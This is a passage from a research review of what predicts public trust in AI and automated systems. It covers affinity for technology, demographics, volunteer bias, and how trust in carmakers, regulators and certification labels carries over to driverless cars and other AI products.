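Doctors with a higher propensity to trust technology relied slightly more on the system. Küper and colleagues measured reliance as how far doctors moved from their first rating toward the system's rating, as a share of the distance between the two. Each extra point on the five-point propensity scale was associated, through trust, with 0.024 more reliance (95% confidence interval 0.008 to 0.042), or about 2% of that distance. These doctors had 15 years' experience on average and seldom changed their minds. Members of the public, who can't judge a skin lesion for themselves, may react differently.

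*Determinants of Laypersons' Trust in Medical Decision Aids* describes an experiment in which 494 US adults judged whether a man with itchy, scaly skin between his toes needed a doctor, then saw advice from a mock symptom checker that always contradicted their answer. People with a higher propensity to trust technology reported more trust in the app but were not detectably more likely to follow its advice. Overall, 78% of participants followed it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies of AI assistance in which propensity to trust also did not predict reliance.

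In *Consumer Preferences for AI-Based Smart Home Medical Emergency Detection Among German Adults*, Jagemann, Baudisch and colleagues (2026) gave the ATI scale to 300 people and had them choose between AI systems that detect falls and other emergencies at home. They expected people with low affinity for technology to be especially wary of sensors in bedrooms and bathrooms. Most of the links they predicted between personal characteristics and preferences did not appear. Price was the most important feature, and 68% of participants leaned towards having no system.

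These results may be weak partly because the ATI scale is too general. *The Impact of AI Generated Content on Decision Making* (2026) describes it as a measure of people's enthusiasm for generative AI, but none of the scale's nine statements mentions AI.

| Study | People | Predictor | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraus and colleagues | Two independent samples | Affinity for technology | Trust in automated driving | Positive |
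| Mosaferchi and colleagues | 19 engineering students | ATI scale | Trust after a ride | Positive, with an implied correlation of at least 0.46 |
| Nair and Bhat | 5,341 US adults | Use of digital devices | Felt safety near driverless cars | −0.107 with enthusiasm and anxiety held equal, about +0.5 otherwise |
| Nair and Bhat | The same | Use of digital devices | Wish to ride | No direct effect, about +0.8 through enthusiasm and anxiety |
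| Küper and colleagues | 223 dermatologists | ATI scale | Trust in a diagnostic AI system | 0.055 points per point (*P* = 0.40) |
| Küper and colleagues | The same | Propensity to trust technology | Reliance, by way of trust | 0.024 per point |
| *Determinants of Laypersons’ Trust in Medical Decision Aids* | 494 US adults | Propensity to trust technology | Trust in a symptom checker | Positive (*P* < 0.001) |
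| *Determinants of Laypersons’ Trust in Medical Decision Aids* | The same | Propensity to trust technology | Following its advice | None detected |

### Why affinity might raise trust

Interest in technology could lead people to use it more, and familiarity could then make them trust it. *Public awareness, trust, perceived usefulness, and willingness to use ChatGPT* reports that people in Saudi Arabia who had used ChatGPT trusted it more for healthcare communication than people who had not (Cohen's *d* = 0.59). *Modeling public trust in AI cognitive capabilities* reports that familiarity with AI was the strongest predictor of trust. But people who trust a chatbot are also more likely to try one, so these surveys cannot show that use came before trust.

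*Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) surveyed 934 people and found that trust in generative AI was more strongly linked to how much they thought they knew about AI (coefficient 0.69) than to how often they used it (0.31). If people learned to trust AI by using it, the gap should be smaller. Some people may simply rate both themselves and AI favourably.

Nair and Bhat tried to separate experience with technology from a general technological lifestyle. With tech-savviness held equal, people who used a voice assistant were more interested in riding in a driverless car, and those who found that their assistant usually responded accurately felt safer sharing the road with one. Under their model, replacing 100 people who had no such experience with 100 who had a good one would add about five who want to ride and three who feel safe. Workers who said that industrial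 robots had affected their jobs for the worse felt less safe around driverless cars. These results give some support to the exposure explanation, although a trusting person may also be quicker to judge that a voice assistant is accurate.

Giving everyone the same amount of exposure tests its effect more directly. *Vision-Integrated LLMs for Autonomous Driving Assistance* (2025) measured the trust of 45 people before and after they briefly used a driving assistant built on a language model. Average trust rose from 50.7% to 60.0%. Trust before and after correlated at 0.61, so people who began with more trust tended to end with more. The study did not test whether affinity for technology caused these differences, but a similar experiment could. If enthusiasts trust a system only because they have used more technology, the gap between them and other people should narrow as everyone gains experience.

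Affinity for technology could also make people expect more benefits from a machine. Someone who enjoys learning every function of a new device may find it easy to imagine working or sleeping in a driverless car. Nair and Bhat's results fit this explanation, since tech-savvy people were more enthusiastic and enthusiasm strongly predicted the wish to ride. But their model treats tech-savviness and enthusiasm as correlated and does not show whether either causes the other. A third trait, such as a general liking for new things, could produce both and yield the same data.

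The third explanation, that a love of novelty lies behind both affinity and trust, has less support. If it were right, people high in openness to experience should trust automated cars more, but Kraus and colleagues found no such relationship. In the original studies of the ATI scale, affinity was also only weakly related to the Big Five traits, which include openness. However, openness covers art and ideas as well as gadgets, and a measure of how much people want to be first with new products might give a different result.

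### Why affinity might lower trust

People with high ATI scores say that they probe systems closely, so they may also find more of their faults.

The strongest behavioural evidence concerns the personality trait of openness. Li, Yao and Shi (2020), in *Personality Openness Predicts Driver Trust in Automated Driving*, found that people higher in openness trusted automated driving less. In a simulator, these people checked on the system more often and took over the driving earlier, more often and for longer. *Supporting Cognition With Modern Technology* suggests that open people may look for more demanding tasks and so rely less on automation. The simulator study shows that curiosity can go with distrust, but not that technology enthusiasts are distrustful, since openness and technology affinity are only weakly related.

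Studies suggest that AI literacy, meaning knowledge of how AI works and how to use it, is linked to both more positive and more negative views of AI. In a Chinese study, *Beyond Risk Reduction*, literacy predicted higher perceived benefits of AI (0.40) and higher perceived risks (0.17). In *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool*, German men with more AI literacy held both more positive and more negative attitudes to ChatGPT. If affinity works partly through knowledge, its effects on perceived benefit and perceived risk may largely cancel out, which would produce the weak overall link that Küper and colleagues found.

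A weak average link between affinity and trust can also hide opposite effects in different conditions. Enthusiasts might trust a good system more than other people do and a bad system less. A study that gave everyone the same mediocre system would then find no link, even though enthusiasts were judging more accurately. To detect this, researchers need to vary the quality of the system. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* describes a suitable design, in which participants read about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app that performs either well or badly. If affinity makes people better judges, the gap in trust between the good and bad versions should be widest among people with high ATI scores.

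The quality of a system can matter far more than who uses it. In *But it sounded confident*, participants rated inaccurate medical advice from a chatbot about 2.0 points lower on trust than accurate advice. Age, gender, health literacy and previous use of chatbots for medical advice made no significant difference. Küper and colleagues found that dermatologists relied slightly more on correct than on incorrect advice, but those with higher affinity for technology were no better at telling the two apart. This is evidence against the idea that enthusiasts find more faults.

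### Age and gender

Affinity might also appear to raise trust because young people and men score higher on both. Jagemann and colleagues found higher ATI scores among younger people and among men, with a correlation of 0.29 between gender and score. In the Pew data, women were less enthusiastic and more anxious about driverless cars than men. Among otherwise similar people, about 14 fewer women than men in every 100 would want to ride in one, and 23 fewer people over 50 than people aged 18 to 29.

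If gender were the only reason that ATI scores and the wish to ride were related, their correlation would equal the product of gender's correlations with each. The gap of 14 in 100 between men and women corresponds to a correlation of about 0.14. Multiplying this by the other correlation, 0.29, gives about 0.04, so gender alone would create only a very small correlation.

Age could explain somewhat more of the link between affinity and trust than gender does. In the Saudi survey, age accounted for 7.4% of the variation in trust, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.27. If age were as closely related to affinity as gender is, it would create a correlation of about 0.08 between affinity and trust. A correlation of 0.3 between the two would remain after adjusting for both age and gender, but one of 0.1 might not.

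Whether men score higher than women on technology affinity depends on the measure. For example, men and women may use laptops equally often, but men may be more likely to say they enjoy exploring technical systems. Nair and Bhat found no gender difference in tech-savviness, so gender could not have distorted their estimate much.

The direction of the age effect is also uncertain:

- *Generative AI use before medical visits*, a Polish survey, found that trust in AI was highest among the youngest respondents and fell steeply from the age of 35.
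- *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* cites studies in which younger adults trusted voice assistants more than older adults did, but trusted automation and self-driving cars less.
- *Do driver’s characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers* use partial automation cites one study in which trust in automated cars fell with age, one in which it rose and one that found no significant relationship.
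- *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026) found no sign that older or more experienced maritime professionals trusted automation less.

If older people trust some systems more than younger people do and other systems less, age cannot explain a consistently positive link between technology affinity and trust. Researchers should still report results with and without adjustment for age, because age could strengthen or weaken the observed link in any single sample.

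### Volunteers who already like technology

Volunteers' fondness for technology may also have affected these results. Mosaferchi and colleagues acknowledge that an engineering background may have raised their students' trust. The Polish researchers recruited through social media, which may partly explain why young people in their sample trusted AI so much. In the symptom-checker experiment, people recruited through an online research platform averaged 4.1 out of 5 on propensity to trust technology, with a standard deviation of only 0.5, so few of them could have deeply distrusted technology.

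The Pew survey is less exposed to this problem because Pew recruited people by dialling random telephone numbers and gave a tablet and an internet connection to those who had none. Even so, 54% of the sample had a bachelor's degree, compared with 28% of US adults.

A narrow range of technology affinity in a sample shrinks the correlation between affinity and trust, as the previous section's example of volunteers showed. It should not by itself shrink the coefficient of 0.055 that Küper and colleagues report, because that figure is the difference in trust for each point of affinity. It only makes the estimate less precise. So a shortage of technophobes among the dermatologists is not enough to explain the lack of a link between affinity and trust.

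Selection on both attitudes could have hidden a modest positive link between affinity for technology and trust in AI. Küper and colleagues recruited most of their participants with a single email to members of a professional association and did not pay them. Dermatologists who love gadgets might take part for fun, whatever they think of medical AI, while those who find gadgets tedious might take part only if they already believe that AI can help their patients. Dermatologists who like neither would not take part. Low affinity would therefore go with high trust more often among participants than in the profession as a whole.

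## How trust in a company or regulator could carry over to its machines

A passenger in a driverless taxi cannot inspect its software, and most people would not understand the code if they could. She may instead judge the car by what she knows about the organisations behind it. She may have used the company's maps for years, or assume that the city would not allow a dangerous vehicle on its streets. If many people judge machines this way, those who trust carmakers and regulators more should also trust driverless cars more.

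Trust in companies and regulators could be linked to trust in autonomous vehicles in three ways. People may judge a car by what they think of its maker. They may count on rules, testing and liability, whoever made the car. Or some people may simply be more trusting than others and rate companies, regulators and cars highly, without one rating affecting another. In that case, a company would not gain riders by improving its reputation.

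### Judging a car by its maker

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, whose 1995 paper gave the most widely used definition of trust, also named three qualities that make someone seem trustworthy. Ability is skill at the task in question, benevolence is concern for the interests of the person who trusts, and integrity is honesty and keeping promises. For a driverless-taxi company, ability is whether its engineers can build a car that brakes for a child, benevolence is whether it would ground its fleet over a fault that regulators had not noticed, and integrity is whether it reports its crashes truthfully. A person can rate a company high on ability and low on integrity.

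These qualities describe people and organisations better than machines, which have no motives. *Achieving Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Renner, Lins and colleagues, 2021) explains that researchers therefore tend to ask whether a technology has the functions a person needs, offers useful help and works consistently. A company's ability directly affects what its cars can do. Its benevolence and integrity affect the cars less directly, for instance through how long it tests a software update before releasing it.

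Some philosophers argue that it is irrational to trust a machine, and that people should trust only the humans who build and deploy it. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2025) reviews this debate. If these philosophers are right, a passenger who sensibly trusts a car is trusting its engineers, and only her opinion of the company matters.

Stewart's 2003 theory of trust transfer describes how trust in a company could become trust in its cars. A person who trusts a familiar source meets something unfamiliar, notices its close connection to the source, and puts both in the same mental category. She then extends her beliefs about the source to the new thing. If the connection seems weak, little trust transfers.

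Trust in a driverless car can come from several sources at once. Renner and colleagues distinguish trust in vehicles, in AI technology, in carmakers and in AI providers. In their survey of 432 people, each of these was linked to trust in autonomous vehicles or the companies that provide them. The finding fits Stewart's theory, but it could also arise if generally trusting people rated everything on the questionnaire highly.

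If people judge a car by its maker, they should trust the same car more when it carries the badge of a better-regarded company. The effect should be larger when that company's other products seem relevant to driving. Bad news about the company that is unrelated to the car, such as a tax scandal, should also lower trust in the car somewhat.

### Counting on rules, testing and liability

People can have structural assurance without a good opinion of the maker. McKnight and colleagues included it in their account of how trust first forms between strangers, and much of the later research concerns online shopping. Someone may buy a coat from a shop she has never heard of because her card company will refund her if the coat never arrives. Likewise, a passenger who thinks a taxi company would cut corners wherever it could may still get in because she believes the regulator would catch it.

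The comparison with shopping is limited because compensation does not undo a spinal injury the way a refund makes up for a missing coat. Liability should therefore reassure passengers mainly by giving the company a strong financial reason to prevent crashes.

Researchers have also stretched the term "structural assurance". *An Empirical Study on the Structural Assurance Mechanism for Trust Building* (2024) quotes early definitions that centre on contracts, guarantees, regulation and oversight, then a later one from research on autonomous taxis that includes the ride-hailing company's own policies. In the paper's own model, "technical" structural assurance includes the vehicle's safety and autonomy, while "social" structural assurance includes government support and media coverage. If a company's promises count as structural assurance, their effect depends on trust in the company. If the car's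 safety counts, a link between structural assurance and trust shows only that people trust cars they believe to be safe.

Under the narrower definition, certification should raise trust even in a car from an unknown maker, especially among people who trust the certifier. Someone who thinks the road-safety agency does whatever carmakers want should give its approval little weight.

### Trusting readily

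In *Who Uses Reputation Information for Their Decision to Trust?*, Twardawski, Köhler and colleagues define general trust as the tendency to believe in the benevolence of others. They treat it as a personality trait, much like the propensity to trust technology. If, for example, general trust correlated at 0.5 with trust in carmakers and at 0.4 with trust in driverless cars, these two links alone would create a correlation of 0.20 between trust in carmakers and trust in the cars (0.5 × 0.4), even if people's opinions of carmakers had no effect on their opinions of the cars.

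The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only one at work.

| Test | Judging by the maker | Relying on safeguards | Trusting readily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a better-regarded brand on the same car | Trust rises | No change | No change |
| Certify a car from an unknown maker | Little change | Trust rises, mostly among people who trust the certifier | No change |
| Compare people with equal general trust | Trust in the maker still predicts trust in the car | Trust in the regulator still predicts trust in the car | Neither predicts trust in the car |

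A survey can make the comparison in the last row only as well as it measures general trust. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning people to read about one brand or another. The two groups will be about equally trusting on average, so a difference in their trust in the car must come from the brand.

### Experiments on companies and brands

Both a car's brand and a report on its reliability influenced trust in an online experiment by Kraus, Forster and colleagues (2019), described in *Two Routes to Trust Calibration*. They introduced 519 people to a car with level 3 automation, which still needs a driver. The researchers sorted six car brands into groups with below-average, average and above-average reputations. They also gave participants a one-page report of an invented test in which the system had proved either reliable or unreliable.

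The title refers to a theory of persuasion by the psychologists Petty and Cacioppo, in which people who are willing to think hard about a message weigh its arguments, while others rely on shortcuts such as a familiar name. The results partly fit this theory, since participants with a high need for cognition (the enjoyment of hard thinking), the trait on which the ATI scale is based, relied more on the test report than others did.

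This may matter for technology affinity too. People who like exploring devices may look up a car's safety record, while others may rely on the brand. This is a guess, since the experiment measured need for cognition rather than affinity. If it is right, the two predictors interact, and a brand's reputation would matter most to people with little interest in technology.

*The primacy of corporate brand trust for new market entrants* reports two experiments, each with a different type of product, in which a new company and its new product shared a brand name. Information about the company affected people's first judgements of trust more than information about the product did, particularly when people read it first. The experiments did not involve AI or driverless cars, but a start-up launching a driverless taxi service in a city where it is unknown is in a similar position.

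Neither set of experiments shows which of a company's qualities people respond to. A carmaker with a good reputation probably seems more able to build a safe car, and perhaps also more honest. To separate the two, researchers could describe the same company as skilled but caught hiding faults, or as open about its faults but less skilled. If people judge driverless cars mainly by ability, the skilled but dishonest company should still earn a fair amount of trust.

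Trust may carry over less easily from a product to its company than from a company to its products. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, paired invented brands with AI products that carried good or bad safety labels. The labels changed how much people trusted the products but not how they rated the brands. However, participants saw 16 unfamiliar brand names only once each before rating the logos, so many had probably forgotten which logo went with which label.

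### Experiments on approval, certification and labels

In *Building Trust in Intelligent Automation*, Koester and Salge (2020) compared five forms of structural assurance for autonomous vehicles: technical, provider, legal, certifier and social protection. They ran a choice-based conjoint experiment with 220 people, who repeatedly chose between imaginary products whose features varied independently. The researchers then worked out from these choices how much weight each feature carried. They found that protection from the law and from outside certifiers may build even more trust than manufacturers' own efforts.

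Preferences also differed between groups of participants, and the advantage of external protection was clearer in some groups than in others. An average ranking of safeguards can mislead a regulator, because one group of passengers might want an independent certificate while another might care more about the manufacturer's promises.

The method suits questions about which safeguard people prefer. It provides weaker evidence of how much a safeguard would change trust outside the experiment, because participants choosing between two vehicles on a screen will almost certainly notice if only one is independently certified, while someone hailing a taxi may never learn who certified it.

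A Norwegian experiment tested messages closer to what a transport agency might put on its website. In *A simple model for complex technology*, Aasvik, Ulleberg and Hagenzieker (2025) surveyed 1,250 people about small self-driving vehicles that passengers would share with strangers. Everyone read that the transport company Ruter was testing these vehicles in Oslo. Each participant then read one of eight combinations of three short texts, each of which had two versions (a 2 × 2 × 2 design).

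In the text about trust, half the participants read that the vehicles had been thoroughly tested, followed traffic rules and had the authorities' approval. The other half read a neutral description of a modern way to travel in cities. The other two texts were about the usefulness of the service and the comfort of riding with strangers.

The approval text raised trust only slightly. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.028) but only about 0.1 standard deviations, half of what Cohen called a small effect. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about the approval would be more trusting about 53 times in 100. The abstract reports no significant impact from the three texts, which matches the other two results but not this one. This result would not be significant under a common correction for testing three texts, which requires a *p*-value below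 0.017.

Among people of the same age, gender and travel habits, those who scored one standard deviation higher on tech-savviness trusted the vehicles 0.13 standard deviations more. The measure combined being among the first to adopt new technology with knowledge of self-driving vehicles and driver assistance. The effect of reading about official approval was therefore about as large as the difference in trust between people who were moderately more tech-savvy and those who were less so. The comparison is only approximate, because the effect of the text is causal and the link with tech-savviness may not be.

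The effect of approval may have been small because the control group already assumed that somebody had approved the vehicles. Aasvik and colleagues describe Norway as a society that trusts its government, and people there may take approval for granted when they read that a transport company is testing vehicles on Oslo's streets. In a country where people doubt that anyone checks, mentioning approval might have a larger effect, or a smaller one because people would not believe it.

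The text also combined testing, traffic rules and approval, so the experiment cannot show whether the authorities' involvement made any difference. The testing alone may have reassured some participants.

Aasvik and colleagues also found no significant difference in intention to use the service between people who had read all three persuasive texts and people who had read none (*p* = 0.33). With only 307 people, this comparison would usually have detected an effect of about 0.3 standard deviations but would probably have missed one of 0.1. Perceived usefulness also predicted intention more strongly than trust did, so a tiny gain in trust would have changed intentions very little.

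Pfeuffer's labels had a much clearer effect. She showed 100 people from Germany and Austria pictures of smart fridges and voice assistants. Some pictures carried a traffic-light label rating how well the product met the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI, with green for high, yellow for intermediate and red for low. The computer paired labels with products at random.

Trust, acceptance and the intention to use the product all rose with each step from red to green. The evidence that the labels mattered was overwhelming, with a Bayes factor of 232 digits. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if an effect exists than if it does not, so it doesn't measure how large the effect was. Every participant also saw all three colours, which made the purpose of the experiment obvious, since someone who sees a green fridge after a red one can easily guess which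 is supposed to be better.

Participants trusted products without a label about as much as products with a yellow one, so they seem to have assumed that an unlabelled product was moderately trustworthy. If Norwegians made a similar assumption about the vehicles in Oslo, that would help to explain why official approval added so little. The result also suggests that a voluntary certificate, which only good products carry, may affect trust less than a compulsory label that exposes poor ones. Buyers may not distrust a product that lacks a voluntary certificate, since its maker may never have applied for one.

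Advertising slogans had no effect on trust, even when a product had no label. The slogans were vague (one translates as "Listens. Thinks things through.") and didn't mention safety or privacy. Still, together with Koester and Salge's results, this suggests that people give more weight to outside assessments than to a company's description of its own product.

The wording of a label seems to matter little. Dorsch and Deroy gave 478 people a definition, attributed to AI experts, of either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI". They then read three short scenarios about AI that helps with route planning, parking or steering, and answered eight questions about automotive AI. Overall acceptance did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.34).

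Two of the eight answers differed. The "trustworthy" group expected the technology to be easier to learn (*p* = 0.048), but with eight tests this could well be chance. They also agreed more strongly that automotive AI cares about people's well-being (*p* = 0.003), with about 1.6 times the odds of giving a higher answer. But they had read a definition in which trustworthy AI should care about ethical norms, so they may only have been repeating it. Their ratings of the technology's competence, their trust that it served their interests and their intention to use it were no higher.

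The experiment had no group without a label, so it cannot show whether either word raised trust compared with no label. It also did not vary who had certified the system, so it tests the wording of labels but gives little information about trust in the organisation that awards them.

### What the experiments favour

Brand reputation, test reports, approval and labels all had some effect on trust when researchers varied this information about a car or product. The experiments did not change participants' personalities, so a general readiness to trust cannot be the whole explanation.

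In Pfeuffer's study, people with more general trust in AI gave higher trust ratings to unlabelled products, which fits Lee and See's suggestion that a person's predisposition matters most in ambiguous situations. Compared with having no label, a green label raised their trust more than it raised other participants' trust, and a red label lowered it more. The larger drop may be partly an artefact, since people who rate unlabelled products near the bottom of the scale can hardly rate red ones any lower. The limits of the scale can't explain the larger rise, because people who rate unlabelled products higher have less room to go up. More trusting people therefore responded most to the labels, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they trust everything alike.

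The experiments support both of the other explanations. Brand effects suggest that people judge a product by its maker, and the results on labels, approval and legal protection suggest that they also count on safeguards. Outside safeguards seem to persuade people more than a company's own assurances, but the evidence for this comes mainly from one conjoint experiment and a study of fridges and voice assistants. Approval of an actual vehicle service raised trust by only about 0.1 standard deviations.

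Certificates can also work without any trust in institutions. A shopper may read a green label as a fact about the fridge, like its energy rating, without thinking about who awarded it. Pfeuffer did not measure participants' trust in the European Commission, and Aasvik and colleagues did not measure trust in the Norwegian authorities. A direct test would first measure participants' trust in the regulator, then tell a random half of them that it had approved the car. If structural assurance depends on institutional trust, the news should raise trust in the car mainly among people who already trusted the regulator.

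The size of the effect probably depends on how much the signal adds to what people already assume. A reassuring sentence about a service that already looks official has little effect. A warning label, or a badge that a buyer compares directly with a worse one, can have a much larger one. Few passengers see driverless taxis with different safety labels side by side, so the smaller effect is the better guide to what a public information campaign would achieve.

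### How questionnaires measure institutional trust

The wording of survey questions about trust in institutions determines which of these explanations the answers can test. Researchers first have to choose which institution to name, because a single driverless taxi may involve a carmaker, a software developer, a company that runs the service and an agency that licenses it. Renner and colleagues give the partnership between Daimler and Waymo as an example of a carmaker working with an AI provider. A question about "the company behind the car" leaves respondents to decide which company it means.

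Averaging a person's trust across institutions hides important differences. Someone who trusts their road-safety agency completely and technology companies not at all might happily ride in a strictly regulated driverless taxi but refuse a loosely regulated one. Someone with middling trust in both would have the same average but might not care how strictly the taxi was regulated.

Questions can also be general or specific to the technology. The table gives invented examples.

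| Question | What it covers | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| How much do you trust large companies? | Business in general | May have little to do with any particular carmaker |
| How much do you trust the national road-safety agency? | One regulator, on all its work | Many people have never thought about the agency |
| Do you trust the agency to keep unsafe driverless cars off the road? | One regulator, on one task | Close to asking whether the cars are safe |
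| Would the company that runs this taxi admit a serious fault? | One company's integrity | Leaves out its ability |

Specific questions usually seem more relevant and should predict trust in driverless cars better, but partly because they overlap with the trust they are meant to predict. Anyone who agrees that the agency keeps unsafe driverless cars off the road has nearly said that the ones on the road are safe. General questions avoid this overlap, but they are more likely to pick up a general readiness to trust. A researcher who wants to know whether confidence in regulators affects trust in the cars could ask both kinds of question and check whether the general one still predicts trust in the cars among people who are equally trusting overall.

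Overlap can also come from how the outcome is measured. Aasvik and colleagues measured trust in the vehicles with four statements, one of which, that the developers put great emphasis on passenger safety, is about an institution. It was less closely related to the other three, and the scale would have been slightly more reliable without it. If another researcher used the same scale to test whether trust in developers predicts trust in vehicles, one of the four statements measuring the outcome would also measure the predictor.

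If all four statements correlated equally with each other, the scale's alpha of 0.89 would imply a correlation of about 0.67 between each pair. The statement about developers would then correlate at 0.76 with the average of the other three statements, but at 0.87 with the average of all four. The extra 0.11 would arise only because the four-statement average includes the statement about developers, so it would not be evidence of trust transfer.

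The last choice is whether to measure trust with one question or several. Large surveys often ask only one question about each institution because they cover many topics. Under the same assumption, one statement from Aasvik and colleagues' scale would have a reliability of about 0.67, compared with 0.89 for all four. Using one statement instead of four would make trust's correlations with other variables about 13% smaller, so an institution measured with one question can look less important than one measured with four.

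A single question about trust also merges ability, benevolence and integrity. Two people may say they have little trust in a transport regulator, one because she thinks it takes favours from carmakers and the other because he thinks it is honest but lacks staff who understand AI. Hiring engineers would help with his concern but not hers. Dorsch and Deroy asked about the three qualities separately, with one question each, but their questions were about the technology. Asking whether a carmaker cares about its passengers makes more sense than asking whether its software does.

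## Trust in carmakers, technology companies and regulators, and willingness to ride

Few surveys on willingness to ride in a driverless car ask separately about trust in each institution, such as carmakers or regulators. In the largest study that measures beliefs about the car and its maker separately, beliefs about the car better predicted willingness to ride. There is less evidence on regulators, and it is more mixed.

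### The car, its maker and its regulator

Waung, McAuslan and Lakshmanan (2021), in *Trust and intention to use autonomous vehicles*, tested whether trust in the vehicle's performance, in manufacturers and in regulation helped to explain why people who saw more risk in the vehicles were less keen to use them. Trust in performance explained part of the effect of worries about performance, and trust in regulation explained part of the effect of worries about privacy and security. The abstract mentions no such role for trust in manufacturers.

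People who fear that an autonomous car will miss a red light may hesitate to ride partly because they doubt the car, while those who fear that it will record their journeys may hesitate partly because they doubt that the rules will protect them.

UM-Dearborn's *How we’ll ultimately learn to trust autonomous vehicles* (2021) describes a study in which participants first read short texts based on research and news reports. Some texts emphasised standards, regulation and research, while others emphasised how quickly manufacturers could bring the vehicles to market. People who read about standards and research trusted both the vehicles and the manufacturers more. Since those texts combined regulation with the companies' own research, we can't tell which of the two reassured people.

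The texts also varied how much control a passenger would have, including whether they could take over the driving. Intention to use the vehicles was lowest when the text emphasised speed to market and passengers had little control. Waung told the university that more control made up for people's concerns about speed. Passengers in a driverless taxi cannot take over, so a reputation for rushing might harm a taxi company more than the maker of a car with a steering wheel.

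Researchers at Ohio State University compared people's views of the manufacturer and the vehicle more directly. In 2020, they surveyed 1,691 US adults about driverless cars and 853 about aeroplanes. Participants used seven-point scales to rate the vehicle's competence and integrity, the manufacturer's competence and integrity, and how likely they were to travel in the vehicle. Each of the four competence and integrity ratings used two statements.

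The table shows how much the likelihood of travelling rose with each extra point of trust among people who gave the same answers on the other three kinds of trust and had the same age, gender, education, politics, experience and knowledge.

| Trust in | Driverless cars | Aeroplanes |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle's competence | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| The vehicle's integrity | 0.31 | 0.05 (not significant) |
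| The manufacturer's competence | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| The manufacturer's integrity | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.05 (not significant) |

For driverless cars, the four kinds of trust together explained 29% of the variation in willingness to ride, on top of the 15% that the other characteristics explained. Trust in the car accounted for most of the 29%, and trust in the manufacturer's integrity added nothing.

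That zero probably understates how much people care about a carmaker's honesty. People who think a company is honest may trust its car more for that reason, but the table compares only people who trust the car equally.

The Ohio State team's next study supports this reading. The team gave each of 938 people one of eight messages, which described either a car or its manufacturer as high or low in competence and high or low in integrity. A high-integrity manufacturer, for example, cared about passenger safety and was open with the public. Willingness to ride averaged 4.76 out of 7 after the high-integrity messages and 4.34 after the low-integrity ones, a difference of about 0.26 standard deviations. The effect did not differ detectably between messages about the manufacturer and messages about the car (*p* = 0.39).

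Messages about competence seemed to matter more when they described the car than when they described the manufacturer. Calling the car competent rather than incompetent raised willingness to ride by 0.60 points, while the same change for the manufacturer raised it by 0.22 points, which could be chance (*p* = 0.145). The difference between these two effects was also not quite significant (*p* = 0.063), so the experiment does not establish that a manufacturer's competence matters less than its car's.

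No group read a neutral message. The effects may therefore come mainly from the negative descriptions, since reading that a company does not care about passenger safety would put most people off. If so, the experiment is better evidence for the effect of a scandal than for the effect of a reassuring advertisement.

Some respondents who said they would trust the car "to have good intentions" may also have been thinking of the people who programmed it, so part of the 0.31 for the vehicle's integrity could reflect trust in its makers.

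### Social trust, governance and technological optimism

Other studies measure trust in institutions as a group. In *Public Acceptance of Fully Automated Driving*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed 441 people about social trust, which in research on risk usually means trust in the people and organisations responsible for managing a technology. They compared its effects on general acceptance of fully automated driving, willingness to pay for it and intention to use it.

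Social trust predicted general acceptance, willingness to pay and intention to use, both directly and through perceptions of risk and benefit. The indirect effect was more prominent for general acceptance, and the direct effect was more prominent for the other two. Perceived benefit mediated more of the effect than perceived risk did. For example, a woman who trusts the authorities may approve of driverless taxis because she expects them to help people who cannot drive, but whether she would pay for one herself seems to depend more directly on her trust. The result does not show whether trust in companies or in authorities mattered more, since social trust can cover both.

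Perceived risk matters more in *The central role of trust and perceived risk* (Kenesei, Kökény and colleagues, 2025), which concludes that good performance and ease of use lead to acceptance only if they also increase trust in the vehicle and so reduce perceived risk. This does not contradict Liu and colleagues, who measured social trust rather than trust in the vehicle.

Kenesei and colleagues also describe a study by Pande and Taeihagh that found a positive effect of trust in governance on acceptance. That study used trust in governance instead of trust in the technology. People who trust the government to manage driverless cars probably also tend to trust the cars, so the effect may partly reflect trust in the cars. A model with both measures would show how much trust in governance adds.

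Tennant, Stares and Howard (2019), in *Public discomfort at the prospect of autonomous vehicles*, asked 11,827 drivers in 11 European countries how they felt about using autonomous vehicles and sharing the road with them, and combined the answers into one score. This is the largest academic survey in this group, but it did not focus on institutions. Drivers who were optimistic about technology, or who already used driving technology, had more positive views. Those who enjoyed driving, or who were more sociable towards other road users, had more negative views, though sociability made less difference among technological optimists.

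Tennant and colleagues explain this through anchoring, the idea that people make sense of something new by connecting it with something familiar. In trust transfer, the familiar thing is a company. But someone might instead connect a driverless car with technology in general, or with years of dealing with other drivers. A driver who likes to wave people through at junctions may dislike a car that can't wave back, whatever she thinks of its maker. Studies that measure only trust in institutions would miss these other influences.

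### Company record and regulation after a cyberattack

Gorine and Khan (2024), in *Perception and Trust in Autonomous Vehicles Post Cyber Security Incidents*, compared a company's record with government regulation in one model. They surveyed 151 adults in the UK and the US who were familiar with autonomous vehicles, about 70% of them men, and measured how five factors related to trust in the vehicles after cyberattacks. The model explained 78% of the variation in trust. Regulation had the smallest path coefficient, and they conclude that it matters less than the other factors. However, regulation also had the strongest simple correlation with trust.

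| Factor | Correlation with trust | Path coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Government regulation | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Severity of cyberattacks | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Perceived safety of the technology | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| Frequency of successful cyberattacks | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| The company's record | 0.60 | 0.27 |

The order changes because regulation overlaps more with the other factors. It correlates at 0.42 with perceived safety and at about 0.5 with each of the two factors about attacks. The other four factors share 0.48 of regulation's correlation with trust. If people think the technology is safe partly because the government regulates it, the coefficient understates regulation's importance.

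The sample of 151 people is also too small to rank the two institutions. The coefficients for the company's record and for regulation differ by 0.08, and the paper's figures imply that chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size.

The model's coefficients also link more severe and more frequent attacks to *more* trust, which makes little sense if respondents were rating how bad attacks are. They were probably rating how much each factor matters to them. If so, people who tend to agree with survey statements would score high on everything, which would help explain why the model fits so well.

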